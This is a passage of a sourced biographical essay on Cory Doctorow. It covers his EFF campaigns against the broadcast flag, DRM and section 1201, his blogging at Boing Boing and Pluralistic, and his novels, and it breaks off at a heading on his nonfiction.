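# Cory Doctorow: his career as blogger, campaigner and author, and how he came to write about AI

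## Early career, digital-rights campaigning and university posts

Cory Doctorow (born in Toronto in 1971) is a Canadian-British science-fiction author, blogger and campaigner for digital rights, the civil liberties of people who use computers and networks. He sold his first story at 17. In 1999 he co-founded a software company, OpenCola. He became a co-editor of the group blog Boing Boing in January 2001, and a year later went to work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US non-profit that defends civil liberties in technology law, policy and standards. His first novel came out in January 2003. He left EFF's staff in January 2006 to write full-time and returned in January 2015 for a new campaign. He left Boing Boing in January 2020 and started his own blog, Pluralistic, the next month.

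Much of his campaigning concerns digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that control what buyers can do with digital files and devices, often backed by laws against breaking them. He argues that DRM harms interoperability, the ability of one product or service to work with another, with or without its maker's consent. *The Internet Heist (Part II)*, on Pluralistic, gives the example of Apple's iWork programs, which let Microsoft users switch to a Mac, keep their documents and go on working with colleagues who used Windows. He has used Creative Commons licences for his own books. These are standard public licences by which an author permits copying in advance, on stated conditions.

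### From OpenCola to EFF

Doctorow came to copyright politics through business. He had attended four universities without finishing a degree. He told the interviewer in Poynder (2006), *NextGen Cyber Activist*, that at one of them, Toronto, he tried a new artificial intelligence programme and found a class of 1,900 students graded entirely by multiple choice. The last was Waterloo, where he wanted to write a hypertext thesis on how the internet would make people weirder. He then had a series of technology jobs, followed by OpenCola, which made peer-to-peer software that let computers exchange files directly.

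OpenCola raised $14 million. But in December 1999 the record industry sued the file-sharing service Napster, and by Poynder's account Napster's investors faced the threat of liability too. Funding for peer-to-peer companies became scarce. OpenCola's backers took control and eventually sold the firm to Open Text, an Ontario software company. Doctorow, who had been forced out and was by then living in San Francisco, looked for another job.

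Doctorow dates his start at EFF to 24 January 2002 in a Pluralistic post marking the twentieth anniversary. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cory Doctorow* also gives 2002, so that year is more likely right than Poynder's 2001. In his post, Doctorow describes his EFF career as largely "figuring out how to use blogging to fight digital dystopia".

### The broadcast flag

Around 2002 the US government wanted television to go digital so that it could auction the old analog frequencies to mobile-phone companies. Film studios would not license their films for digital broadcast without protection against copying, but federal rules forbade broadcasters to scramble signals sent over the air. An industry committee, the Broadcast Protection Discussion Group, set out to find a way to prevent copying without scrambling. Billy Tauzin, a powerful congressman, had promised to turn whatever the group agreed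 on into law.

The committee's answer was the broadcast flag, a single bit in the data that accompanied a programme. *The Internet Heist (Part I)*, the first post in Doctorow's January 2022 Pluralistic series on the affair, describes what the rule would have required. A receiver that found the bit set to one had to treat an unscrambled programme as though it were scrambled. It had to encrypt the video before saving it and pass it only to approved devices, which also had to keep it encrypted. All these devices had to resist modification by their owners.

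EFF objected that nobody could confine such a rule to televisions. With the right software and some cheap components, an ordinary computer can receive radio signals, including digital TV, so a rule about TV receivers could cover every computer. EFF attended on behalf of GNU Radio, a project that wrote this kind of software and published it for anyone to change. A ban on modifiable receivers would have outlawed GNU Radio's software.

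Welborn (2005), in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, a briefing for Congress, explained that digital video, unlike videotape, loses no quality when copied, and that content owners such as the studios feared for their later income from DVDs and cable. They told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, that without protection their best programmes would move to pay television. On that view, the flag protected free TV. But Welborn noted that an hour of high-definition video could take 10 to 15 hours to download, and the FCC itself conceded that the threat was "not imminent". In *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation*, submitted to the FCC in December 2002, von Lohmann, Doctorow and Schoen called the problem "nonexistent".

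By his own account, Doctorow began working on the flag on his first day, after an EFF supporter had stumbled on a late-night meeting at a broadcasters' convention in Las Vegas. Anyone who knew about the committee's meetings could attend for $100, but the committee had no website and gave no public notice. Welborn describes the process more mildly, as open to all except the press. EFF started a blog called "Consensus at Lawyerpoint", where it announced upcoming meetings and posted detailed notes within hours of each one. EFF's April 2002 appeal to supporters, *Act Now to Stop BPDG from Hobbling Digital TV*, appeared in a newsletter that also pointed readers to the blog.

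According to Doctorow's account in Pluralistic, the publicity made computer and electronics companies much harder to control. Studios and large technology firms began taking doubters into private "subcommittees" and returning to announce that everything was resolved. The doubters were concerned about Table A, an appendix that was supposed to specify which kinds of DRM would qualify. When it finally appeared, it had no technical criteria. A lock would qualify if enough studios approved of it, and the only approved locks were ones that earned royalties for Intel, which had helped design the flag and supplied the committee's technology chair. The final report, in June 2002, included long appendices of dissent.

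Tauzin had lost interest by then, so the studios took the plan to the FCC. The commission adopted it in November 2003 for receivers made from 1 July 2005. Nine organisations sued, including several library associations and, according to a Public Knowledge press release, EFF.

In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (available on FindLaw), the judges unanimously threw out the flag rule on 6 May 2005, on the narrow ground that the FCC lacked authority to make it. An agency may regulate only what Congress has placed in its charge, and the FCC could cite no law that mentioned anything like the flag. It relied instead on "ancillary" jurisdiction, which lets it make rules in support of its duties if the subject falls within its founding act. The act covers a television set while it is receiving a broadcast, but the flag took effect only once the broadcast was complete.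 The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the rule also conflicted with copyright law. To bring the case, the petitioners had to show that the rule would hurt one of their members. They satisfied the court with an affidavit from a librarian at North Carolina State University, whose library put clips from a Univision programme online for a Spanish course.

It is hard to say how much the blog contributed. The FCC passed something close to the committee's draft despite the publicity and thousands of public objections, and the court did not base its reasoning on public opinion. Doctorow mentions a more likely benefit, which is that EFF knew the rule thoroughly when it came to fight it because it had sat through the meetings. The broadcasters' president, in TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag*, warned that viewers might lose the best programmes on local television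 and promised to go back to Congress.

The studios also wanted to close what they called the analog hole. Anyone can record a film from a screen's analog output, or point a camera at the screen, regardless of the flag. So they proposed an inaudible and invisible watermark, and a law requiring recording devices to switch off when they detected it. Two congressmen introduced such a bill in 2005. Doctorow argues that the idea contradicts itself, because nobody will miss a watermark they can't perceive. This shows that a pirate loses nothing by removing the watermark, but not that removing it is easy, which is an engineering question.

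### London, and the return to EFF

In 2004 Doctorow moved to London for EFF. His title there was European Affairs Coordinator, according to *Cory Doctorow*, a 2005 speaker's page from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. EFF has since written that he held the European job for four years, which seems to count his whole time on staff. He helped set up the Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, and took to haranguing passers-by about copyright from a soapbox at Speakers' Corner in Hyde Park. He left the staff in January 2006 but stayed on as an EFF Fellow, and EFF gave him its Pioneer Award in 2007.

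He returned to EFF in January 2015 as a consultant to its Apollo 1201 Project, which aimed to get rid of DRM altogether. His job was to press for the repeal of laws that protect DRM, help with lawsuits and encourage companies to sell products without locks. *Kill all DRM in the world forever, within a decade* (2015), a Berkman Center talk at Harvard that October, set a ten-year deadline for eliminating DRM.

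### Section 1201

The number in the project's name refers to section 1201 of the US copyright act, which Congress added in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It also bans distributing tools for doing so. The office's slides, *Section 1201 of Title 17*, give the example of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to watch it on an unauthorised player. Getting past a lock that prevents only copying is legal in itself, though the copying may not be. In practice one lock often controls both access and copying, as on a DVD. Every three years the government can grant exemptions to people whom the ban keeps from lawful uses.

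Doctorow objects that the ban applies even when no one infringes a copyright. Most modern devices contain copyrighted software, so a manufacturer that puts a lock around it can invoke the law against people who only want to repair the device or make a compatible part. EFF's examples include printer cartridges, games consoles and cars. Security researchers also risk penalties for finding and publishing flaws. Doctorow calls the result "felony contempt of business model". He cites a five-year prison sentence and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, but doesn't mention that the statute reserves these maximum penalties for people who act wilfully and for commercial or private financial gain.

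Rights holders believe the law makes digital sales possible. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Section 1201*, Congress meant it to prevent piracy and support new ways of distributing works to the public. A streaming service, for instance, can rent out a film cheaply only if the customer cannot easily keep it. The Association of American Publishers adds that access to a work normally depends on the owner's consent, usually in exchange for payment and within limits, and compares the ban to an ordinary law against trespass. The comparison fits a streaming catalogue well but a printer badly, because the person locked out of the printer owns it.

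### DRM in web browsers

EFF made its most public attempt to limit section 1201 at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web. In 2013 the W3C took up Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), a standard way for browsers to communicate with the separate software that unlocks protected video. Doctorow was EFF's representative there. After a formal objection failed, EFF offered a deal, which he described in a later letter published by EFF. EFF would drop its opposition if W3C members promised not to use laws like section 1201 in connection with EME unless they also had another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. This would stop a studio from suing a researcher merely for breaking the lock.

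W3C's leadership would not impose the promise. Another member, the Center for Democracy and Technology, proposed a much narrower one that covered only researchers who exposed leaks of private data, and EFF reported that Netflix's representative dismissed it out of hand. In July 2017 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web and W3C's director, approved EME. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* gives his reasons. He argued that people would watch encrypted video anyway, and that watching it inside the browser was safer than installing plugins. W3C had tried several times to reach consensus on the promise and failed, and he did not think a minority's request should block work that the members had chartered.

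The decision concedes a good deal to EFF by recommending that companies not use the law against security and privacy research, and by accepting that the ban on circumvention reaches further than copyright does. But the recommendation is not binding, and the dispute was over whether companies should be bound. EFF replied that the benefits Berners-Lee listed, including accessibility and privacy, depend on outsiders being free to examine and adapt the software, and that section 1201 takes away that freedom.

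Opponents forced a vote, which EFF described as the first appeal against a director in W3C's history. They lost, with 108 members voting for EME, 57 against and 20 abstaining (W3C, 2017). W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day in the letter that Doctorow signed. In *Reflections on the EME debate*, W3C's chief executive credited the critics with improving the standard's security, even though they never got the promise they had sought.

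In 2016 EFF sued the government on behalf of Matthew Green, a computer science professor, and Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an inventor, arguing that section 1201 violates the constitutional right to free speech. In 2019 a district court dismissed the broad claim that the law is invalid for everyone but let the two men continue with claims about their own work, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024). EFF appealed on the broad claim and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2024). The appeals court's central holding was that breaking a lock is conduct and a law against it does not regulate speech, according to Mondaq's legal summary, *DC Circuit Rejects First Amendment Challenge to the DMCA*.

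The decade Doctorow had allowed ended in 2025 with section 1201 still in force. He remains a special advisor to EFF, and in an October blog post, *Bundestrojaner* (Doctorow, 2026), he still calls its departing head "our" executive director.

### University posts

Doctorow's university appointments began in the year he left EFF's staff. All of them are visiting, affiliate or honorary.

| Institution | Post or degree | Dates |
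|---|---|---|
| University of Southern California | Fulbright Chair in public diplomacy | 2006–07 |
| University of Waterloo | Scholar in Virtual Residence | from 2009 |
| Open University (UK) | Visiting professor | 2009–10; listed as current in January 2026 |
| MIT Media Lab | Research Affiliate | ended, according to MIT |
| University of North Carolina (South Carolina in one older biography) | Visiting Professor of Practice, library and information science | listed as current in January 2026 |
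| Cornell University | A.D. White Professor-at-Large | 2024–30 |
| Open University | Honorary doctorate, computer science | 2012 |
| York University (Canada) | Honorary doctorate, laws | by January 2026 |

A visiting professor teaches or lectures temporarily or occasionally, and usually earns a living elsewhere. A research affiliate works with a laboratory without joining its staff. Cornell's professors-at-large keep their other work and make short visits to the campus over a six-year term. An honorary doctorate recognises achievement and requires no study. The Fulbright year was probably the closest to an ordinary academic job. Poynder reported that Doctorow was to spend a year in Los Angeles teaching classes on DRM and researching a book about it. Waterloo appointed him to the same independent studies programme he had left in the 1990s without a thesis.

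Biographies of Doctorow disagree on whether he is still affiliated with the MIT Media Lab. His own, last updated on 28 January 2026, lists the affiliation as current, but the lab's *Cory Doctorow* lists him as a "Past Member" and "Former Research Affiliate", and the lab is the better authority on its own members. A 2026 speaker's page at MIT Technology Review also lists the affiliation as current, but its wording is so close to his own biography that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

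The accounts of Doctorow's Open University post may not actually conflict. The 2009–10 dates belong to a first appointment. An older biography, IAPP's *Cory Doctorow*, calls him a "visiting senior lecturer", while the current one calls him a "Visiting Professor". Two or more successive appointments would explain both titles.

Sources disagree on whether Doctorow's Carolina post was in North or South Carolina. An older biography at NISO, a standards body for libraries and publishers, gives South Carolina. His own biography gives North Carolina, as does the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cory Doctorow*. This favours North Carolina, but all three name a "School of Library and Information Science", which was for years the name of South Carolina's school. The school at Chapel Hill, North Carolina's main campus, has long been called the School of Information and Library Science, so it is quite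 possible that a much-copied biography contains a mistake.

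## Blogging, from Boing Boing to Pluralistic

Doctorow had been blogging for a year when he went to work for EFF in January 2002. He published his first post on Boing Boing on 13 January 2001 and wrote tens of thousands more there over the next 19 years. Boing Boing is a group blog about technology, science fiction, civil liberties and other subjects that interest its editors. Most of its posts are a link or a picture with a few lines of comment.

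### Boing Boing and its business

Mark Frauenfelder and his wife, Carla Sinclair, founded Boing Boing in 1988 as a zine, a small amateur magazine, and photocopied 100 copies of the first issue. The fifteenth issue had a print run of 17,500 and was the last on paper, because two distributors went bankrupt owing the couple tens of thousands of dollars. They began running articles on a website in 1995. In January 2000, while researching a magazine article, Frauenfelder started using the site as a blog to learn how blogs worked. He tells this history in an anniversary post, Boing Boing (2020).

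*Inside the Wild, Wacky, Profitable World of Boing Boing* (Walker, 2010) traces Doctorow's arrival to January 2001, when Frauenfelder posted a patent drawing of what turned out to be the Segway scooter. CNN picked it up, and the site went from a few hundred readers a day to 5,000 visits. Frauenfelder was about to go on holiday and asked Doctorow, who also wrote for Wired, to fill in. Frauenfelder remembers Doctorow as an early reader who sent in so many suggestions that he offered him an account. Both stories could be true. Frauenfelder had been posting two or three items a week, and Doctorow posted seven or eight a day, sometimes more. Frauenfelder says traffic "shot through the roof". David Pescovitz joined by March 2001 and Xeni Jardin in 2002.

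Boing Boing's "About" page names Frauenfelder and Sinclair as the founders and Doctorow as a longtime co-editor. People often call him a co-founder by mistake, as Larkin (2026) did in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way*, published in the Harvard Gazette in October. The confusion may date from 2004, when he helped set up the company that runs the blog.

By then hosting cost nearly $1,000 a month, and the editors were paying it themselves. They had tried a "donate" button within a year of the blog's launch, according to Masters of Media's *93 Wonderful Things* (2007). John Battelle, a co-founder of Wired, formed a company called Happy Mutants with the four editors and Sinclair, and asked the editors which four advertisers they most wanted. Apple declined, but Google, O'Reilly Media and Wired each paid $3,000 a month for three months, or $27,000 in all. Walker reports that by 2010 the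 blog had annual revenue of more than a million dollars and about 2.5 million visitors a month. The Daily Dot has estimated 5 million. The blog now also earns commissions from an online shop and runs some sponsored posts.

The editors had plenty of offers from investors and buyers around 2006 and 2007 and accepted none. Doctorow, who had already seen investors take control of OpenCola, told Walker that he didn't want a job, and that selling to a company like Yahoo would just mean having one there.

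### The Sony BMG rootkit

In 2005 Sony BMG, one of the largest record companies, was selling music CDs with copy-protection software on them. When a buyer put one of these CDs into a Windows computer and accepted the licence, the disc installed XCP, a program that limited how many copies they could make. XCP included a rootkit, software that alters the operating system to hide things from the computer's owner. It hid every file whose name began with a certain five characters, no matter who had put the file there, so anyone writing a virus could hide it by giving it the right name. Owners who found XCP and deleted it by hand risked disabling their CD drives.

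Mark Russinovich, a Windows specialist, found the rootkit on his own computer and described it on his blog on 31 October 2005. Boing Boing picked up the story the same day. Over the following weeks Doctorow collected new findings from researchers, reporters and readers in a series of round-ups, with a timeline for people new to the story. Malicious programs soon began using the rootkit to hide. Sony BMG then offered a removal tool, and researchers at Princeton showed that the tool left computers open to attack by any website the owner visited.

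By mid-November the company was recalling the discs, after selling about two million of them. On 21 November EFF and the state of Texas filed separate lawsuits. A settlement in 2006 gave buyers replacement discs along with free downloads or a small payment. Doctorow was still on EFF's staff when it sued, so he was blogging about his own employer's lawsuit.

Boing Boing can't take all the credit for the recall, because Russinovich and the Princeton researchers made the important discoveries and newspapers also covered the story. The blog helped by collecting technical findings from many places and keeping them in front of a large audience for weeks. It also simplified the story. In February 2006 it ran the headline "Sony BMG demotes CEO for deploying DRM", which Doctorow reprinted in Pluralistic (2026). The chief executive had in fact swapped jobs with the chairman after a long dispute between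 the label's two parent companies, in which the CDs were at most one of the issues.

### Unchecked posts and the Le Guin dispute

Boing Boing's editors did not copyedit or check one another's posts. Gyford (2005) complained that a blog with so much advertising ought to spend some of the money on checking facts. One of his examples was a post by Doctorow about a man arrested for trying to hack a website that collected donations for tsunami victims. Relying on a message from an unnamed mailing list, Doctorow reported as fact that the man had merely used an unusual browser.

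The best-known complaint about his blogging came from the science-fiction writer Ursula K. Le Guin. In 2007 Doctorow posted the whole of "On Serious Literature", a one-paragraph satire she had sent to the fanzine Ansible. In October she objected through Andrew Burt, a vice president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of America. The complaint, which she had approved and which Gawker's *Cory Doctorow accused of copyright violation* quotes, was that Doctorow had copied the entire work without permission and left out her copyright notice. The post also carried a Creative Commons licence that purported to let readers copy and alter her story.

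Burt was an unfortunate messenger because he had earlier sent a mistaken takedown notice that removed one of Doctorow's own novels from a document-sharing site, and Doctorow had since set his email program to delete Burt's messages unread. Orlowski reports in *Ursula le Guin dings surly Boing Boing* that the blog first shortened the story without apologising. Doctorow then took it down and apologised, but said he had believed that quoting a single paragraph from a noncommercial publication for comment was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. According to Cinerati's *Ursula K LeGuin, Cory Doctorow, and Copyright* (2007), Le Guin accepted the apology "in all good faith", though she found it "a bit clouded with arguments and self-justification".

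Bloggers were divided. Techdirt's *Ursula K. Le Guin Resigns From Authors Guild* (2009) sided with Doctorow on the grounds that he had posted only one paragraph, as part of a favourable commentary. wolfinthewood (2007), who had dealt with copyright as the editor of a poetry anthology, responded to Doctorow's apology by arguing that fair use never covers an entire work, however short. That is too strict, because American courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market, and copying the whole work counts against the copier but does not decide the case. But fair use could not excuse the licence, because Doctorow had no right to give away permissions that belonged to Le Guin, and as a longtime promoter of Creative Commons he should have known that.

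### Leaving Boing Boing

Doctorow's last day at Boing Boing was 29 January 2020. In *20 years a blogger* (Pluralistic, 2021), he wrote that his departure "wasn't planned, and it wasn't fun, but it was definitely time". He later described it on Pluralistic as "overdue and amicable" (2022) and as a tough decision but the right one (2023). He remained a co-owner. Neither he nor Boing Boing seems to have explained the departure more fully in public.

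He still had popular accounts on Twitter and Tumblr, but the companies could close them whenever they liked. He spent three weeks thinking about what to do. On the big platforms, he would have to keep guessing which posts the algorithms would show to his own followers. He would control a new website, but it might have no readers.

Doctorow settled on POSSE, short for "Post Own Site, Syndicate Everywhere", an idea from the IndieWeb movement, whose members publish on their own websites. A writer using POSSE publishes the original on a site he controls, then posts copies on the platforms with links back to it. If a platform closes his account, he keeps all his work and loses only one way to reach readers. Doctorow launched Pluralistic using this approach on 19 February 2020.

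### How he makes an edition

In 2021 Doctorow described his working day. He got up at five, made coffee and went through his RSS feeds, which collect new posts from many websites in one place. After an hour or two he had narrowed the posts down to three or four stories. He gave each one a title, a subtitle and subject tags, and made an illustration from public-domain or openly licensed pictures.

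He drafted each post as a Twitter thread, in pieces of no more than 280 characters, because Twitter had the tightest limits of the places he published. He then copied the text into a file on his computer, pasted it into Tumblr, and recut it for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, which allowed him 500 characters at a time. He published the Twitter thread last because he could not edit it afterward, and he tended to find mistakes while making the other copies.

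For the first two months he also formatted the website and newsletter by hand, using a checklist, and sometimes spent hours finding his errors. Then Loren Kohnfelder, a pioneer of cryptography who read the blog, wrote to report bugs in its feed and offered to help. Over about a month, Kohnfelder wrote Python scripts that turn a single file containing the day's edition into a web page, a newsletter and a summary thread for social media. Doctorow doubts that he could have kept going without the scripts.

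Doctorow still had to do some of the work himself even with the scripts. He later added Medium, a site for essays, and by February 2026 he was writing the post first and then adapting it for the newsletter, Medium, Tumblr, Twitter and Mastodon. None of these services makes that easy. Twitter's tool for publishing threads usually failed partway through a long one, and Tumblr's editor worked so badly that he wrote the HTML himself. Microsoft had bounced thousands of newsletters sent to Hotmail and Outlook addresses. He reckons that a mistake takes ten times as long to fix at each later stage, so he now has a language model on his laptop look for typos before he runs the scripts. He planned to leave Twitter once he had his own server for Bluesky, a rival network. By October, the menu on his site had a link to Bluesky but none to Twitter.

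Pluralistic has no advertising and does not track its readers. Its website, feed and newsletter collect no statistics, so Doctorow does not know how many people read them, and the audience cannot be compared with Boing Boing's 2.5 million. He prefers to judge his work by what readers write to him about it, although those who write may not be typical. He says he is free to write about what interests him instead of what attracts a large audience. The same privacy does not extend to the copies on Twitter and Tumblr, which he has warned readers carry "mass-scale, unrestricted, third-party surveillance and advertising".

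He had published 550 posts by February 2022, 767 by February 2023 and more than 1,500 by February 2026. He seems to be counting whole editions, since he says that 550 posts meant publishing on 75% of days. He averaged about 275 a year for the first two years, then published 217 in the third and has averaged at least 244 a year since. The essays have also become longer. He publishes them all under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone republish them, even commercially, if they credit him. Some magazines do so for free, while others pay him to edit or adapt a piece.

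### The Memex Method

Doctorow calls his way of working the Memex Method, after a desk-sized machine for storing and linking documents that the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. When he finds something interesting, he explains it to strangers in a short public post, and the effort of explaining helps him remember it. The post goes into a searchable archive, which also holds a copy of everything he wrote for Boing Boing. Each morning he rereads what he posted on that date one, five, ten, fifteen, twenty and twenty-five years earlier, and republishes the best headlines. He compares this to folding the dry edges of dough back into the middle. When something new happens, he writes an essay connecting it with this older material. He revises his ideas as readers respond, and draws on the essays for his speeches and books.

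His idea of the "reverse centaur" went through all these stages. Here, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person made to assist a machine. He used the term in a post's headline on 17 February 2021. In December 2025 he lectured on it at the University of Washington and posted the text. The old headline reappeared in his daily review in February 2026, and that June he published a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. By September he was discussing the book at Harvard.

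Doctorow has good reason to value the method. He says his recent books, which grew out of the blog, are the most successful of his career. He had seven books in production in February 2023, but he had written plenty before Pluralistic, so the blog can't account for all of his output. For a while he also gathered leftover links into long Saturday essays, but he gave them up after 33 because he couldn't remember what was in them. This suggests that explaining material helps him more than archiving it.

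The method also makes it easy for him to repeat himself. Most of the links in his sixth-anniversary post lead to his own earlier writing. Some of this is natural in an anniversary post, but he also links to himself when he is arguing a point. To support his view that there is nothing unethical about copying web pages in bulk to analyse them, for instance, he links only to a 2023 post of his own. Readers have to search that post for any outside evidence. An error in an old post can also pass into an essay, and then into a talk, without anyone checking it again.

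Pluralistic has no editor to catch such errors. Volunteer readers, above all Gregory Cherlin, send in corrections, but mostly of typos and only after publication, when the emails and Twitter threads can no longer be corrected. Doctorow cites the maximum penalties for breaking digital locks without saying whom they apply to, which an editor would probably have queried. His books do go through a publisher, but he does not always take the advice. In February 2026 he sent back the copyedited introduction to the paperback of *Enshittification*, his 2025 book about the decay of online platforms. He had marked about a third of the queries "stet", meaning "leave as is".

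## Novels and nonfiction books

Doctorow says he has written more than 30 books. He wrote the first, a manual called *The Complete Idiot's Guide to Publishing Science Fiction* (2000), with the novelist Karl Schroeder. Commercial publishers have released most of the others, but he has often experimented with how he sells them and what readers may do with them.

### Free downloads

Tor Books, a large science-fiction publisher, published *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom* in January 2003. Doctorow put the whole text on his website at the same time, making it the first novel released under a Creative Commons licence. Readers could copy and share it as long as they did not charge for it or adapt it. In February 2004 he switched to a licence that also allowed derivative works, such as fan fiction, though still not for profit. He released *Little Brother* on similar terms in 2008.

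Doctorow reported in Forbes in 2006 that people had downloaded the book from his site 30,000 times within a day and more than 700,000 times in three years, and that Tor had printed it six times. He believed that most of these people would never have bought the book, that a few read the file instead of buying a copy, and that a larger number tried the file and then bought one. The six printings show that free copies did not ruin sales, but not that they helped, because nobody knows how the book would have sold without them.

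A common objection is that giving books away works only for writers who are already well known. Doctorow replies that a writer's problem is obscurity, not piracy, which would mean that unknown writers have the most to gain. He was a first-time novelist in 2003, but he had won the John W. Campbell Award for best new science-fiction writer in 2000 and was posting every day on a popular blog, where he could announce the book for free. Most beginners using the same licence would not have that audience.

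In 2010 he tried the idea without a publisher. *With a Little Help* collected stories that had almost all appeared before. Readers could name their own price for the ebook and audiobook, order a paperback with a choice of four covers, or pay $275 for a limited-edition hardcover. Doctorow posted the income on his website. Mark Shuttleworth, who founded the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, paid $10,000 to commission the one new story. That was a lot for a short story, but a payment from one rich admirer is little evidence of whether free copies persuade ordinary readers to pay. Doctorow went back to Tor for his next novels.

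Doctorow seems to have stopped giving new novels away after 2013. The menu on his website, *Cory Doctorow's Literary Works*, offers free downloads of every novel up to *Homeland* (2013), but not of *Walkaway* (2017) or anything later. He now sells ebooks and audiobooks from his own shop, without DRM or a licence agreement. He says he earns twice as much on these as on copies sold elsewhere, because he is both the retailer and the author.

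### Audiobooks without Audible

Amazon's Audible is by far the largest seller of audiobooks, and it puts DRM on every audiobook it sells, even if the author objects. Section 1201 bans tools for removing DRM, so customers who switch to a rival can't easily take their audiobooks with them, and the more they have bought, the more they lose by leaving. Doctorow argues that this also gives Audible power over writers and publishers, because they have to sell where the customers are.

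Doctorow refuses to sell his audiobooks on Audible. Publishers have little interest in audio rights they can't use there, so he keeps the rights, pays for a studio and narrator himself, and sells the recording in advance on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. His 2020 campaign for *Attack Surface* raised about $267,000. Backers were mostly preordering the audiobook or ebook, so the money was closer to sales revenue than to donations, and it had to cover the recording and Kickstarter's fees. In May 2026 he was running another campaign, for *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (Doctorow, 2026).

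Crowdfunding has not fully made up for the money Doctorow loses by refusing to sell on Audible. He has written that his agent estimates the loss at enough to pay off his mortgage. Few authors could afford that, or could find thousands of buyers without a retailer.

### The novels

In *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, nobody has to work or die. People back up their minds and wake in cloned bodies if something kills them. Whuffie, a running score of how much other people esteem someone, has replaced money, and anyone can look it up instantly. Volunteers run Disney World, where the people who maintain the old-fashioned rides fight a group that wants to replace the rides with experiences sent straight to the brain. In a 2016 column for the magazine Locus, Doctorow rejected some readers' view that Whuffie was a proposal. He argued that a reputation economy would be even more unequal than one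 based on money, because popular people find it easiest to win more approval. The plot fits his argument, since the hero's score collapses and he loses his home and friends just when he needs help.

*Little Brother* is about surveillance. After terrorists bomb a bridge and the underground railway in San Francisco, the Department of Homeland Security detains Marcus Yallow, a 17-year-old hacker, and his friends. It releases him after several days but keeps his best friend. Marcus sets up Xnet, a network where teenagers can communicate out of the department's sight, and uses it to organise resistance.

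Readers also learn some technology and mathematics from the novel. Marcus explains, for example, why mass surveillance catches so few terrorists. In a city of 20 million people with ten terrorists, a test that is right 99% of the time will wrongly flag 1% of the innocent, about 200,000 people. Even if it finds all ten terrorists, only about one suspect in 20,000 is guilty. Marcus's friends create more false alarms for the police by scrambling the data on people's travel passes, so that ordinary commuters seem to have made suspicious journeys.

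*Little Brother* had spent six weeks on the New York Times children's bestseller list by early July 2008. The hacker Peiter Zatko said in 2013 that the National Security Agency was giving the book to recruits to show them another point of view. In 2014 a school principal in Pensacola, Florida, took it off a summer reading list because it presented questioning authority as a good thing. The publisher sent the school 200 copies.

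In *Homeland* (2013), Marcus has to decide what to do with a huge collection of leaked documents while he works for a political candidate. *Attack Surface* (2020), a novel for adults, follows Masha, who builds surveillance systems for a living and secretly helps some of the protesters they target. She learns that encryption can't protect people indefinitely from a government that can also arrest them. Doctorow argues that secure technology gives a movement time to organise, but that only politics can make people safe. This corrects the impression *Little Brother* can give that clever teenagers with the right software can keep people safe on their own.

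Several novels between these deal with copyright and work. *Makers* (2009) follows inventors who build things out of cheap and discarded technology. In *For the Win* (2010), young people who are paid low wages to earn virtual money in online games form a union. The hero of *Pirate Cinema* (2012) runs away to London after his habit of remixing films gets his family's internet connection cut off.

*Walkaway* returns to a world where machines can make nearly everything, but here a few extremely rich families own almost all of it. Some people walk away to abandoned land, where they build what they need from scrap and freely shared designs. When newcomers take over an inn and want to rank everyone by contribution, its founder leaves to build another rather than fight them. So Doctorow had come to treat a reputation score as something to escape. In *The Lost Cause* (2023), set in California in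 the 2050s, young people want to build homes for climate refugees, and an older generation of armed nationalists tries to stop them. Both novels are solarpunk, science fiction about people building a decent life under environmental strain. In both, Doctorow assumes that the technology exists and the obstacle is who controls it.

The Martin Hench novels have no science-fiction elements. Hench is a forensic accountant who traces hidden money, and the series mostly runs backwards through his career. In *Red Team Blues* (2023) he is 67 and looking for stolen keys to a cryptocurrency. *The Bezzle* (2024) moves from a pyramid scheme selling hamburgers to companies that overcharge prisoners and their families. The title is the economist J. K. Galbraith's word for the wealth that seems to exist after an embezzler has taken the money and before the victim notices. *Picks and Shovels* (2025), set in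 the early years of the personal computer, turns Doctorow's old argument for interoperability into a thriller. Three clergymen sell computers to their congregations and alter the printers and disks so that customers must keep buying supplies from them. Former employees found a rival company that makes products compatible with the machines.

### Awards and critical opinion

*Down and Out* won the Locus Award for best first novel. *Little Brother* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, the Sunburst and the Prometheus in 2009, and was a finalist for the Hugo. *Pirate Cinema* and *Homeland* also won the Prometheus, which a libertarian society gives to fiction about freedom. The Canadian Science Fiction and Fantasy Hall of Fame inducted Doctorow in 2020. *Picks and Shovels* was a finalist for the 2026 Locus Award for best science-fiction novel, according to Reactor's *Here Are the Winners of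 the 2026 Locus Awards* (2026).

Critics have been less generous than the juries. SF Encyclopedia's *Doctorow, Cory* describes his fiction as competent but "perhaps less remarkable" than his nonfiction. It compares his fast plots with older science fiction in which virtue and skill at solving problems were much the same thing. It calls *Little Brother* "one-sided, polemical, joyously didactic" and close to wish-fulfilment in places, but suggests that it may be the book that first showed his gifts clearly.

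Both judgements seem right. *Little Brother* leaves readers understanding false positives, which few thrillers do, but the officials who oppose Marcus have hardly any good arguments. Masha in *Attack Surface* is a more interesting character because she is partly to blame for what she is fighting.

### Nonfiction before *Enshittification*

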